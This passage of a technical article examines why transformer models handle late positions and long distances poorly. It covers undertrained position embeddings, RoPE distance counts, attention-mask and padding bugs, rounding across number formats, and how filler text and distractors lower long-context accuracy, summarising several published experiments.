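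When training and test passages had similar lengths, the gains were 0.2 to 0.7 points. BERT gained the most, and Tao and colleagues suggest that one reason is its pretraining, which used 128-token sequences for 90% of the steps. ELECTRA and RoBERTa were pretrained on 512-token sequences throughout. On NewsQA, whose long articles leave almost no padding to move, F1 was 70.96 without the method and 70.93 with it. NewsQA is a useful control because a method that worked for some unrelated reason might have helped there too.

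Random Padding also made almost no difference on MNLI, a sentence-pair classification task (92.69% against 92.61%). Tao and colleagues conclude that it can't help text classification, where the model reads only [CLS]. MNLI is a poor test of this claim, because most of its texts have fewer than 100 words and never reach the badly trained positions.

### Positions with no gradient

Singh and colleagues prove that a learned absolute position vector gets no training signal if no training text reaches its position. The loss doesn't depend on the vectors beyond the longest training sequence, so their gradient is exactly zero at every step. They keep their random starting values unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step and so moves these vectors towards zero.

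In the copying experiment, the one-layer model with a learned position table had about 7% accuracy beyond the 16-token training limit, compared with 5% for guessing. The attention head kept attending to the same place within the training range, wherever the target was. Stretching the position table, reusing its last trained vector and rescaling the position numbers each left accuracy at chance.

A larger model with two layers and four heads, which had to copy at every position, reached 37% on 48-token sequences, close to the share of positions it had trained on (16/48). With RoPE, the same model scored 100%.

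This extreme case is rare in BERT-type models because pretraining reached most positions at least occasionally and software usually cuts texts off at the end of the position-embedding table. It can arise when a developer enlarges the table and then trains on short texts.

### With RoPE, long distances are rare

RoPE has no table of learned position embeddings, and position affects its attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so a position is not undertrained just because it is late.

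Long distances are. A sequence of length $|s|$ contains $|s| - d$ pairs of tokens at distance $d$, so over a whole training set the count is

$$f(d) = \sum_s \max(|s| - d,\, 0)$$

In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the distances between tokens in SlimPajama, a large text collection, cut into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more less than 5%. If every sequence had been full, the shares would still have been only 25% and 6.25%. Most of the imbalance therefore arises because any sequence contains fewer long distances than short ones, and filling every sequence would do little to remove it.

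In full sequences of 4,096 tokens, only 1.6% of token pairs are at least 3,584 tokens apart. In an encoder that uses the [CLS] output, these are the distances from [CLS] to the last 512 tokens, and a model trained on short texts has not been trained on any of them. In a language model, they are the distances from the last token back to the first 512, so the shortage of training pairs affects the beginning of the input. An and colleagues tested 13 open language models on finding facts planted in a long text, with the question at the end, and most failures involved facts in the first third of the text.

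They also trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Every 10 billion tokens, they measured the effective length, the longest input in which the model could still find at least two of four planted numbers. The model with the larger window reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, and the other needed about a trillion. But when each model's effective length reached 1,280, it had seen that distance about 100 billion times. Two models are a small sample, but the close match suggests that effective length depended on how often the model had seen a given distance in training.

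Results from STRING, a method by An and colleagues that needs no further training, add some support. STRING replaces the rarest distances with shorter, well-trained ones at inference, while keeping each token's nearest neighbours in order. Averaged over seven models, it raised the score for finding planted numbers from 67.8 to 85.7. Shorter distances also weaken RoPE's own decay, so the gain can't be attributed to better-trained distances alone.

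Shared parameters can still adapt to short distances. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) trained small two-layer models on 4,096-token sequences made of blocks, with related tokens inside each block. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the models shifted towards slower rotations, with speed roughly inversely proportional to block length. Slow rotations can distinguish long distances, which fast ones can't because they repeat too soon. A model whose training data rarely required it to use distant text may therefore have query and key matrices that suit short distances, even if it processed many long sequences.

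### Testing the undertraining lemma

The survey by Mohsin and colleagues turns the shortage into a theorem, the positional undertraining lemma. It fixes an attending position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, and writes $p(j)$ for the probability that $j$ contributes to the training signal for $i$. It assumes that $p(j)$ falls to zero as $j$ approaches the maximum length $L$. With limits on the size of the gradients, and a step size $\eta$, the parameters $\theta$ behind that pair can move by at most

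$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[\theta_T - \theta_0] \rVert \le \eta\, T\, C\, p(j)$$

in $T$ steps, where $C$ is a constant. The survey concludes that attention to distant tokens stays near its starting value and ends up weaker than attention to nearer ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption. In a causal model $j$ comes before $i$, so for a fixed $i$ a larger $j$ is closer. If late positions are rare, the lemma implies that the nearest tokens get the least training, which is the opposite of the intended result. An and colleagues' SlimPajama count, which the survey uses as evidence, is a count of distances. Replacing $p(j)$ with the probability of the distance $i - j$ would repair this part.

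The proof has a more serious problem. It splits the gradient into a part that passes through the pair $(i, j)$ and "terms not passing through" it, then drops the second part. That is valid for a parameter that only this pair uses, but all pairs share the query and key matrices, so training on common pairs also changes the attention from $i$ to $j$. The RoPE model of Singh and colleagues is a counterexample for absolute positions. It was trained on sequences of at most 16 tokens, so $p(j)$ was zero at position 40, yet it attended to the right place every time in 48-token sequences.

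Attention in an untrained model is close to even, so an untrained head would give the tail of the input a share of attention roughly proportional to its length. A weight near its starting value is therefore not necessarily small.

The argument that late positions are undertrained still holds when each position has its own parameters. A learned vector for position 500 can change only through its updates, and a position that never occurs gets none, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' proof. If the argument is restated in terms of distance instead of position, it should also hold for models that learn a separate bias for each distance. For RoPE, the restated argument is a reasonable guess about long distances, supported by An and colleagues' experiments but not by the proof.

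### Most predictions need only nearby text

Counting pairs still overstates how much practice a language model gets at long distances, because most next-token predictions don't need distant text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how little preceding text a model needs to predict the next token correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 above its second choice. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, hiding the earlier text with the attention mask. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

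The count included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it excluded every case where the model needed distant information and failed to use it. A stricter measure, where the short text had to reproduce the model's whole probability distribution, gave a weaker result. At the tightest setting, a sizeable group of predictions needed nearly all of the input, mainly in the shorter documents.

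*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 32,000-token stretches of US government reports, first with the full text in view and then with only a local chunk of about 4,000 tokens. For 1.42% of tokens, the model gave the correct token at least seven times as much probability with the full text as it did with the chunk. For 25.20%, it did better with the chunk alone. The training loss averages over all tokens, so the few that benefit from long-range attention have little effect on it.

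More long-context training helps. In a 1.22-billion-parameter model, the loss on those rare tokens was still falling after about 100 billion tokens of training on long sequences.

The choice of documents also matters. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, extended a 3-billion-parameter model to 128,000 tokens, using 6 billion training tokens in each run. Training on naturally long documents gave scores about 2.5 and 3.3 points higher on two test suites at full length than training on documents packed together to the same length. Both kinds of sequence fill every position, so they give each position the same number of updates. Selecting documents in which more than 5% of tokens depended on distant text added a further 3 to 5 points on average, mostly on retrieval tasks.

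All this training on nearby text favours the tail in a language model, but not in an encoder that reads from [CLS].

### Checking a model

A histogram of training lengths, measured in tokens after truncation and without padding, is the first thing to check. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for text and images, gives separate token counts at 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. It also distinguishes naturally long documents from packed ones, which is worth copying. If the developer hasn't published the lengths, the sequence lengths of each training stage are a rough substitute.

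The histogram gives the update counts directly. A learned vector at position $j$ gets an update from every text that reaches it, and for RoPE the formula for $f(d)$ gives the number of pairs at each distance. Suppose a training set has 700 texts of 300 tokens, 200 of 1,000 and 100 of 4,096:

| Position or distance | Texts that update a learned vector there | Token pairs at that distance |
|---|---|---|
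| 0 | 1,000 | 819,600 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 719,600 |
| 500 | 300 | 459,600 |
| 3,840 | 100 | 25,600 |

The middle of the tail gets 10% of the updates that position 0 gets, and distance 3,840 occurs 3% as often as distance 0. The training that late positions get also depends on how the loss is averaged over texts. If a batch contains one 4,096-token text and one 256-token text, the long one gets 94% of the weight in the loss when every token counts equally and 50% when every text does. *Youtu-VL 2.0* weights texts by the square root of their length in its longest stage, which would give the long text 80%.

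If a model has a position table but no published training data, a plot of vector length against position may show a sudden step after the last trained position, because Singh and colleagues found that untrained vectors either kept their starting length or shrank to nearly nothing.

Loss at each position shows whether the shortage of training at late positions hurts the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a sound protocol to measure it. The paper takes 10,000 documents that all reach the full length, so that early and late positions come from the same documents, cuts them to the same number of tokens and averages the loss at each position. It then groups positions into bins that double in size. In a 4,096-token input, the last bin covers half the text, so additional 512-token bins would show the tail in more detail. Loss normally falls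 as context accumulates and then levels off, so a rise near the end may mean that late positions are undertrained.

A flat loss curve is only weak evidence that the model handles late positions well. If the model's loss rose by 2 nats on each of the 1.42% of tokens that need distant text, the average loss would rise by less than 0.03 nats. Scoring the tokens selected by Qiao and colleagues separately would show the failure clearly. For an encoder, a similar test is to mask words at different positions and compare the losses, or to group answers by their true position in the text.

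Late text also differs from early text, so a rise in loss at late positions may come from the content. In a model with learned positions, the same 100-token passage can be run at positions 1 to 100 and again at 412 to 511, with [CLS] kept at 0. The content is then the same, so any sizeable difference in loss comes from the position vectors. The same test on a RoPE language model should show almost no difference if every position number shifts together, because the distances between tokens stay the same.

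## Testing the effect of padding tokens

With a correct attention mask, padding tokens can't take attention from later tokens or any others. When the mask is missing, or the software reads the output from the wrong position, the result often still looks plausible. Running the same input with and without padding and comparing the outputs catches most of these mistakes.

### The test

Suppose the 4,096-token input shares a batch with an input of 8,192 tokens, so the software adds 4,096 padding tokens to it. The test takes four runs:

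1. Run the input alone, without padding. Save the scores the model gives to each possible next token (or class), the attention weights of the reading position, and every token's vector before the first layer and after each layer.
2. Repeat the first run with nothing changed.
3. Run the input alone, with the padding and its mask.
4. Run it in the batch with the longer input.

The second run shows how much the results vary when the setup stays the same. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) repeats the unbatched run in every measurement, and in its valid runs the repeat never changed a predicted token. The third run separates the effect of padding from that of batching.

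The output scores should match across all four runs up to rounding, and the weights on the padding slots should sum to exactly zero. The tail attention mass should also match if the tail is defined as the last 512 *real* tokens.

Comparing hidden vectors helps find the cause of a mismatch. Each real token's vector should match the same token's vector from the unpadded run. If the vectors differ before the first layer, the model has probably added the wrong position vectors. If they differ only after the first layer, the mask is the most likely cause. If every real token's vector matches and the output still differs, the software is reading or averaging vectors from the wrong slots.

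### How much rounding to expect

Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums on a computer, and GPU software chooses the order partly by the shape of the data. Padding and batching both change that shape. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the differences by running sequences of equal length, which need no padding, alone and then in a batch of 32. The table gives their results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over 32,640 predictions. The "gap" is the difference in score between the model's two highest-scoring candidates for the next token.

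| Number format | Typical change in the gap | Change exceeded in 0.1% of predictions | Predictions where the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 (32 bits) | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| fp16 (16 bits) | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bf16 (16 bits, fewer digits) | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

In bf16, differences of a few tenths are normal, so it is best to run the test in fp32, where even a difference of 0.01 needs an explanation.

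The differences also depend on length. In bf16, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap in about 54% of predictions at 384 tokens and in none at 512, so a perfect match at one length doesn't rule out rounding differences at others.

Trying several amounts of padding can also expose bugs that a test with one amount would very likely miss. In *Bug Report*, Hugging Face user atbolsh ran the third step on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with a 282-token prompt that included an image, trying 13 amounts of left padding between 1 and 64. For twelve of them, the largest change in any token's score was between 0.4 and 0.7, which is ordinary for bf16. With 7 padding tokens it was 40, and the model's top prediction became a special audio token. The user later traced the fault to total lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 32 (here 289), and Google staff reproduced it. Text-only prompts were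 unaffected.

Long generated texts are a poor basis for comparison, because one changed token can change everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same questions under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bf16, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of an answer varied by about 9,200 tokens. In fp32 both figures were zero. A difference between two long answers in bf16 is therefore weak evidence of a padding fault, and the scores for the first generated token are a better comparison.

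### What visible padding does

If the mask is missing, the padding tokens join the softmax like any other token. Let $Z$ be the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the real tokens and $Z_p$ the same sum over the padding. The padding's share of the attention is

$$p = \frac{Z_p}{Z + Z_p}$$

The real tokens keep their proportions but share only $1-p$ of the weight. If $o$ is the head's original output and $\bar v$ the weighted average of the padding's value vectors, the new output is $(1-p)\,o + p\,\bar v$, so it has moved by

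$$o' - o = p\,(\bar v - o)$$

The head described in the section on length gives the deciding sentence 42% of its attention, with $Z$ equal to 7,044. If the 4,096 padding tokens score the same as ordinary tokens, $Z_p$ is 4,096 and $p$ is 0.37, so the sentence's attention falls to 27%, as it did when ordinary text doubled the input. If $\bar v$ is 1.5 away from $o$, the output moves by 0.55. If the padding instead scores 5 points below ordinary tokens, $p$ is only 0.004 and the output moves by 0.006 at the same distance.

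Visible padding therefore reduces the tail's share of attention, as any added text would. Dividing the tail mass by $1-p$ (0.63 here) corrects for this, but the correction is exact only in the first layer, because the padding has already changed the vectors that later layers use.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove a bound on the shift as a lemma in a theory of learning from examples in the prompt. If no value vector is longer than $C_V$, then

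$$\lVert o' - o \rVert \le 2\,C_V\,p \le 2\,C_V\,m\,e^{-\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the number of padding tokens and $\Delta$ is how far some real token scores above the highest-scoring padding token. The first inequality follows from the formula above, since $o$ and $\bar v$ are both averages of value vectors and can't be more than $2C_V$ apart. The second is much looser. With 4,096 padding tokens and a lead of 5 points, $m\,e^{-\Delta}$ is about 28, although $p$ can never exceed 1, and the lead must pass 8.3 points before this version rules anything out. With an exact mask, $p$ is zero and so is the shift.

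Tong and colleagues also extend the bound to the whole network by multiplying each layer's shift by the most that later layers could amplify it, then adding the results. If each of 32 layers can amplify a difference by 10%, the limit is about 200 times the shift in one layer. They caution that this is a worst case. The bound also requires the real tokens to keep their position numbers.

### Common failures

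Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* gives an example in which a BERT classifier receives a one-token input. Without padding, its two scores are −0.1008 and −0.4061. With five unmasked padding tokens, they become 0.1317 and −0.1683, and adding the mask restores the original values exactly. The gap between the two scores barely changes (0.305 without padding, 0.300 with unmasked padding), so the predicted probabilities are nearly the same in all three cases, and comparing only the predicted class would have missed the error.

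The library's tokenizer normally creates the mask. If a developer passes only token IDs to the model, the library may not create one, because some models have no padding token and some users want padding to stay visible. In a causal language model, unmasked padding can affect the real tokens only if it is on the left, because the causal mask already hides padding on the right from them. In an encoder, unmasked padding on either side affects the real tokens.

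Language models need padding on the left during generation because they continue from the last position. Hugging Face's *Text generation* shows Mistral 7B continuing the list "1, 2, 3" in a batch with a longer prompt. With padding on the right, it produced "1, 2, 33333333333" because it never learned to continue from a padding token. With padding on the left, it correctly continued with 4, 5 and 6.

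This mistake was easy to make because the tokenizer pads on the right by default. In *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, ManasVardhan and raushan describe a 2026 change that makes Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline switch to left padding automatically. They also fixed the right-padding warning, which had appeared wrongly for models such as Qwen3 because it checked only whether the last token matched the padding token. Code that calls the model without the pipeline still has to set the padding side.

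Encoders that use the [CLS] vector usually have padding on the right, which leaves [CLS] at position 0. With padding on the left, code that reads position 0 gets a padding token's vector instead.

The choice of padding token can also cause problems, since many developers reuse the end-of-text token. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids this in training because the loss skips padding tokens, so a model padded with end-of-text tokens would never learn when to stop. *VoidPadding* (2026) describes a related problem in diffusion language models, which fill in a block of text in any order and use attention in both directions. These models are trained with end-of-text tokens as padding, and during generation they can fill the block with them too early. In one such case with the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, masking attention to the end-of-text tokens already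 placed recovered the correct answer.

In the Hugging Face forum post *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi reports adding four padding tokens to the left of "Hello, my dog is cute" with a correct mask. GPT-2 had continued the unpadded text with a sensible sentence, but now it repeated "hello" ten times. The position numbers counted the padding, so the first real word had moved from position 0 to position 4. A reply advised keeping each word's position number the same regardless of padding.

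GPT-2 is particularly sensitive to shifted positions because it learns a separate vector for each one. Its attention sink also depends on the vector for the first position, which no visible token had in this run, and that may be why the output collapsed completely. Shifting all position numbers together barely affects a RoPE or ALiBi model, so a model like Llama can pass the test with code that breaks GPT-2. The usual rule, which atbolsh's script follows, is to count the visible tokens up to each slot and subtract one. Two padding tokens followed by three real ones then get positions 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the first two don't matter because the mask hides them. Random Padding shifts position numbers on purpose, but only during training.

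**Reading the output at a padding token.** Software that reads the output from the last position gets a padding token's vector whenever the text is padded on the right. The mask stops other tokens from attending to padding but doesn't stop a padding token from attending to the real text. Its vector therefore contains some information about the input, and the results can be mediocre instead of obviously wrong. The longest text in each batch has no padding, so it isn't affected. This error is a likely cause if accuracy is normal for the longest text and poor for the others, or if accuracy changes when the texts are batched differently.

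If a 256-token text is padded to 4,096 tokens, 94% of the vectors averaged by an unmasked mean pool come from padding. The embeddings of short texts then tend to look alike, regardless of their topic.

Entropy measurements also need to exclude padding. Attanasio and colleagues leave it out of both each token's entropy and the average over attending tokens. The second exclusion is easy to forget, but in a 100-token text padded to 512, four fifths of the attention matrix's rows belong to padding tokens, so an average over all rows mostly reflects what padding attends to. The first exclusion is necessary in their formula even with a correct mask, because its second softmax turns zero weights back into positive ones. In this example, including padding would give an entropy near ln 512, or 6.2 nats, compared with about 4.6 for the real tokens alone.

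### Padding left visible on purpose

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested ten instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts. They marked the padding as real input to imitate a missing attention mask.

On 128 everyday instructions, the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors of padded and unpadded runs, averaged over all layers, dropped most in the two Llama 2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters) and the smallest Qwen models. It dropped less in Llama 3 and 3.1, and changed little in the Gemma models.

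Answer quality followed roughly the same pattern. On 128 questions with reference answers, scores for overlap in wording and meaning fell sharply with four or more padding tokens in both Llama 2 models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 answered normally with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight and produced gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models' scores did not fall and sometimes rose.

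The social bias test used a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers, with results plotted for Llama 3.1 8B. More padding lowered the bias score on questions about age. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, the score rose up to 16 padding tokens and then fell, so the effect had no consistent direction. Large amounts of visible padding also made this model less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

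Four visible padding tokens added to a 20-token prompt would take a sixth of the attention if all scores were equal. They also occupy the start of the input, where attention sinks form. Himelstein and colleagues didn't measure attention weights, so their results don't show whether dilution, a displaced sink or an unfamiliar input caused the damage. They also didn't test other meaningless tokens for comparison. The differences between models could partly reflect the choice of padding token, since Llama 2 doesn't define one and the user has to choose. On a 4,096-token prompt, four visible padding tokens would take only about 0.1% of the attention at equal scores, so the thresholds found here probably don't carry over to long inputs.

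### Models that learned to use padding

Text-to-image models usually pad every prompt to a fixed length and don't mask the padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested whether this padding carries information in six such models, using 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. The experiment encoded each prompt with its padding, then replaced the vectors of the prompt's words with vectors from an input of only padding. If the image still matched the prompt, the information must have come from the padding.

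The padding contributed almost nothing at this stage in the four models whose text encoder stayed frozen while the image generator trained, but it contributed a lot in the two whose text encoder trained along with the generator. One of these two, LLaMA-UNet, made images closer to the normal ones from the padding alone (a distance of 0.48) than from the words alone (7.37).

In LLaMA-UNet, the padding tokens nearest the prompt carried the most information about it. *Padding Tone* split the padding into fifths and generated images from one fifth at a time. The score for how well the image matched the prompt was 0.30 for the first fifth, 0.23 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The paper suggests that the causal mask or the position encoding causes this decline. Training also matters, because scaling down the weight changes from fine-tuning reduced the number of padding tokens the model used.

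FLUX, one of the models with a frozen encoder, used its padding later, while generating the image. Its image patches and text tokens attend to each other, so information can move into the padding during generation. Images made from the padding alone scored 0.22 against the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the words alone. Padding that had never been combined with a prompt scored 0.10. The words carried the content, and the padding mostly carried visual style, such as the cosiness of a living room.

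If a model learned to rely on padding, the correct baseline is the padded run, not one with the padding masked or removed. FLUX often left out important details when run without padding, while Stable Diffusion XL, which ignores its padding, gave consistent images either way.

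## Testing the effect of filler text

Visible filler dilutes attention wherever it appears in the input. It can also move the real content farther from the reading position, depending on where the filler is placed and which token the model reads from.

### Filler before and after the content

Suppose someone adds 4,096 tokens of filler to the 4,096-token input. In an encoder, filler before the content goes between [CLS] and the content, because [CLS] has to stay at position 0. In a language model, it goes just after the start token, which keeps the attention sink in place. Filler after the content goes at the end of an encoder's input, but between the content and the question in a language model's input.

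| Model | Filler | Distance from the reading position to the content | Can the content attend to the filler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder reading from [CLS] | Before the content | Grows by 4,096 | Yes |
| Encoder reading from [CLS] | After the content | Unchanged | Yes |
| Language model reading from the last token | Before the content | Unchanged | Yes |
| Language model reading from the last token | After the content | Grows by 4,096 | No |

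The last column helps identify a cause. When filler follows the content in a language model, the causal mask keeps the filler from changing the content's vectors, so any damage must arise at the question or in the answer. In the other three cases, the filler also changes the content's vectors.

The idealised RoPE head from the section on encoders shows how much the placement of filler can matter. With base 10,000, a matching 20-token sentence about 100 tokens from [CLS] gets 28% of the attention in a 4,096-token input. Adding 1,000 filler tokens after the content lowers that share to 24%, while adding them before the content lowers it to about 2%, because the sentence is then 1,100 tokens from [CLS]. This agrees with the earlier finding that placeholder text changes an embedding more at the beginning of a document than at the end.

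Filler before the content can also do harm in other ways. In a model with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, it moves the content to later position vectors, even if the distance between the content and the reading position stays the same. If the filler pushes the input past the model's length limit, truncation removes the end of the content.

### Setting up the test

The test keeps the question and the relevant content fixed and varies the type, length and position of the filler. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) built a dataset this way in *Same Task, More Tokens*, and their rules for choosing tasks are worth copying. The model should answer most questions correctly without filler, so that there is room for accuracy to fall. The facts should be invented, so that the model can't answer from memory.

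At least three kinds of filler are useful: repeated symbols such as slashes, unrelated prose, and related distractors, which resemble the content but don't answer the question. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) had a language model check every distractor and removed those that contained the answer, which would have served as evidence instead of filler.

Testing three kinds of filler at four lengths and in two places gives 24 conditions, plus one without filler. With 100 questions, that is 2,500 runs, but at 80% accuracy each condition still has a standard error of 4 points, so a 5-point loss could easily be noise. With 600 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points. Using the same questions in every condition also helps, because the results can be compared question by question.

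Each run should record accuracy, the length of the model's reply, and the attention from the reading position to the deciding sentence, to the tail and to the filler. The tail must be the same 512 tokens of content in every condition. If 4,096 tokens of filler follow the content, the last 512 tokens of the input are filler, so the usual formula for tail mass would measure attention to filler.

A second series of tests keeps the filler at 4,096 tokens and moves it in steps from before the content to after it. This separates the effect of competition from that of distance, as in the section on length.

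Most published experiments don't record accuracy and attention together. Many test closed models, whose attention weights outsiders can't read.

### Attention to a prompt as text follows it

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures what happens to a prompt as more text follows it. The prompts averaged about 30 tokens, and the text after them came from human-written Wikipedia articles. The experiment therefore directly tests the effect of filler after the content, but it only approximates a model writing its own long answer.

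If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more would get a share of $P/(P+t)$. For a 30-token prompt, that is 19% after 128 further tokens and 1.4% after 2,048. In the first layer of the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the later text, out to 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% around that trend. From 64 tokens on, the prompt's share of attention multiplied by $P+t$ stayed between 6 and 11. Even attention would have made it about 30, so the prompt got between a fifth and a little over a third of its even share.

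The rule predicts that each doubling of the text halves the prompt's attention, but one doubling cut it by only a quarter and another by more than 60%. A test at just two lengths could therefore get the rate badly wrong. Xiang suspects that these swings occur because RoPE's rotations drift in and out of phase with distance, but hasn't shown it. The second layer followed the rule less closely, with attention falling somewhat more slowly than one over length.

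The prompt's influence also fades more slowly than these attention weights suggest. Xiang ran two different prompts followed by identical text and measured how much the resulting hidden vectors differed. Beyond the first few layers of the same model, the difference shrank roughly as the length to the power −0.58. At that rate, ten times more text would leave about a quarter of the difference, compared with a tenth if it shrank as one over length. Tokens that attended to the prompt early on pass some of its information to later tokens.

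To test whether competition causes the fading, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores by just enough to offset the dilution expected if attention were spread evenly. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, this lowered the exponent in the last layer measured from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same boost to a stretch of the later text lowered it only to 0.53. However, boosting the prompt's scores also raised perplexity by 16%, so the altered model did not behave quite like the original.

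The kind of filler also matters. In the deeper layers of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the prompt's trace faded more slowly when the sentences after it were in random order than when they formed a coherent article. Coherent text may give those layers something recent and relevant to attend to. If so, tests with shuffled or repetitive filler underestimate how quickly the prompt's trace fades in real documents.

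### Lengthening the input while the task stays the same

Levy and colleagues tested five models of the time, including GPT-4, on true-or-false questions that require combining two facts. They gave each question at lengths from 250 to 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68 as the questions got longer. Guessing would score 0.5, so the models lost more than half of their margin over chance.

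Accuracy fell whether the two key paragraphs stood at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, though it was often highest at the end, as one would expect from models that predict from the last token. Most surprisingly, accuracy also declined with length when the filler consisted only of copies of the key paragraphs, so that models didn't have to find them among irrelevant text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did lose less accuracy in this condition than with irrelevant filler. Dilution can't easily explain the decline, because any attention to the copies was still attention to relevant text. Some of the errors look more like failures to follow instructions. On longer inputs, models more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, answered "false" too often, or gave the answer before the reasoning.

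Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out the possibility that models do worse on long inputs because they can't find the evidence. They placed up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, and separately had the model recite both word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on such problems fell by 24.2%. This is good evidence that the model could still retrieve the text, but it doesn't prove that the model used the text equally well when answering, because the model is told exactly which text to retrieve only when reciting.

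They then moved the evidence next to the question and put only whitespace in front, so the distance never grew. At 30,000 tokens the accuracy of Llama still dropped by up to 20 points and that of Mistral 7B by up to 17. Larger closed models coped better with whitespace, here placed between the evidence and the question:

| Model and task | Accuracy without whitespace | Change at 7,500 tokens | At 15,000 | At 30,000 |
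|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 87.8 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.0, school maths | 83.2 | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 82.4 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0, multiple choice | 81.9 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| GPT-4o, coding | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0, coding | 86.0 | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

Dilution should do more damage as the whitespace grows, but most of these rows show no such trend. GPT-4o lost as much on maths at 7,500 tokens as at 30,000. That looks more like a reaction to an unusual prompt than an effect of length.

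The paper's title is also too strong for its last experiment, which masked the filler completely. Llama's coding accuracy fell by 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens and by 19.4 points with visible whitespace. Masked tokens can't compete for attention, so the drop presumably comes from the gap they leave in the position numbers, as in the masking experiment with Qwen2.5 described in the section on length.

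Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers more models, 18 in all, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Chroma sells a database for retrieving text, so it has a commercial interest in finding that long inputs lower accuracy. In the main test, models had to find one planted sentence in a pile of essays or research papers, at eight lengths and eleven positions. Accuracy declined with length, and faster when the question's wording was less similar to the sentence. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The sentence's position made no notable difference, so the U-shaped profile described earlier doesn't appear in every task, even in models that lose accuracy with length.

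### Related distractors

Gao and colleagues fixed the input length at 128,000 tokens and varied only the filler. Each input contained a passage with the answer, surrounded by either a repeated sentence or random Wikipedia passages. They then replaced a growing share of this filler with related distractors, which they chose by keyword search for their resemblance to the question. Replacing the first 10% usually caused most of the drop in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, it caused 58% of the drop.

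The softmax predicts this shape. The head from the section on length gives the deciding sentence 42% of its attention at 4,096 tokens, when every ordinary token scores five points below it. Suppose distractor tokens score only two points below the sentence, so each gets as much attention as $e^3$, or about 20, ordinary tokens. If a tenth of the other tokens are distractors, the sentence's share falls to 20%. If all of them are, it falls to 3.5%. The first tenth therefore accounts for 57% of the fall. The close match with the measured 58% is partly luck, because the scores are made up and accuracy isn't proportional to attention.

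Levy and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since unrelated passages from books mostly hurt more than paragraphs from the same task. But they left out any paragraph that mentioned the people or places in the question, so their similar filler shared a style with the content but couldn't be mistaken for the answer. The distractors in the later experiment were chosen because they could be. Researchers should therefore describe their related filler precisely or test both kinds.

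### Models of 2026

In the most recent test of this kind, *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of a problem and labelled them as old data. All five models they tested reason at length before answering. The table gives results on 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy without filler | With filler | Reasoning tokens without filler | With filler |
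|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

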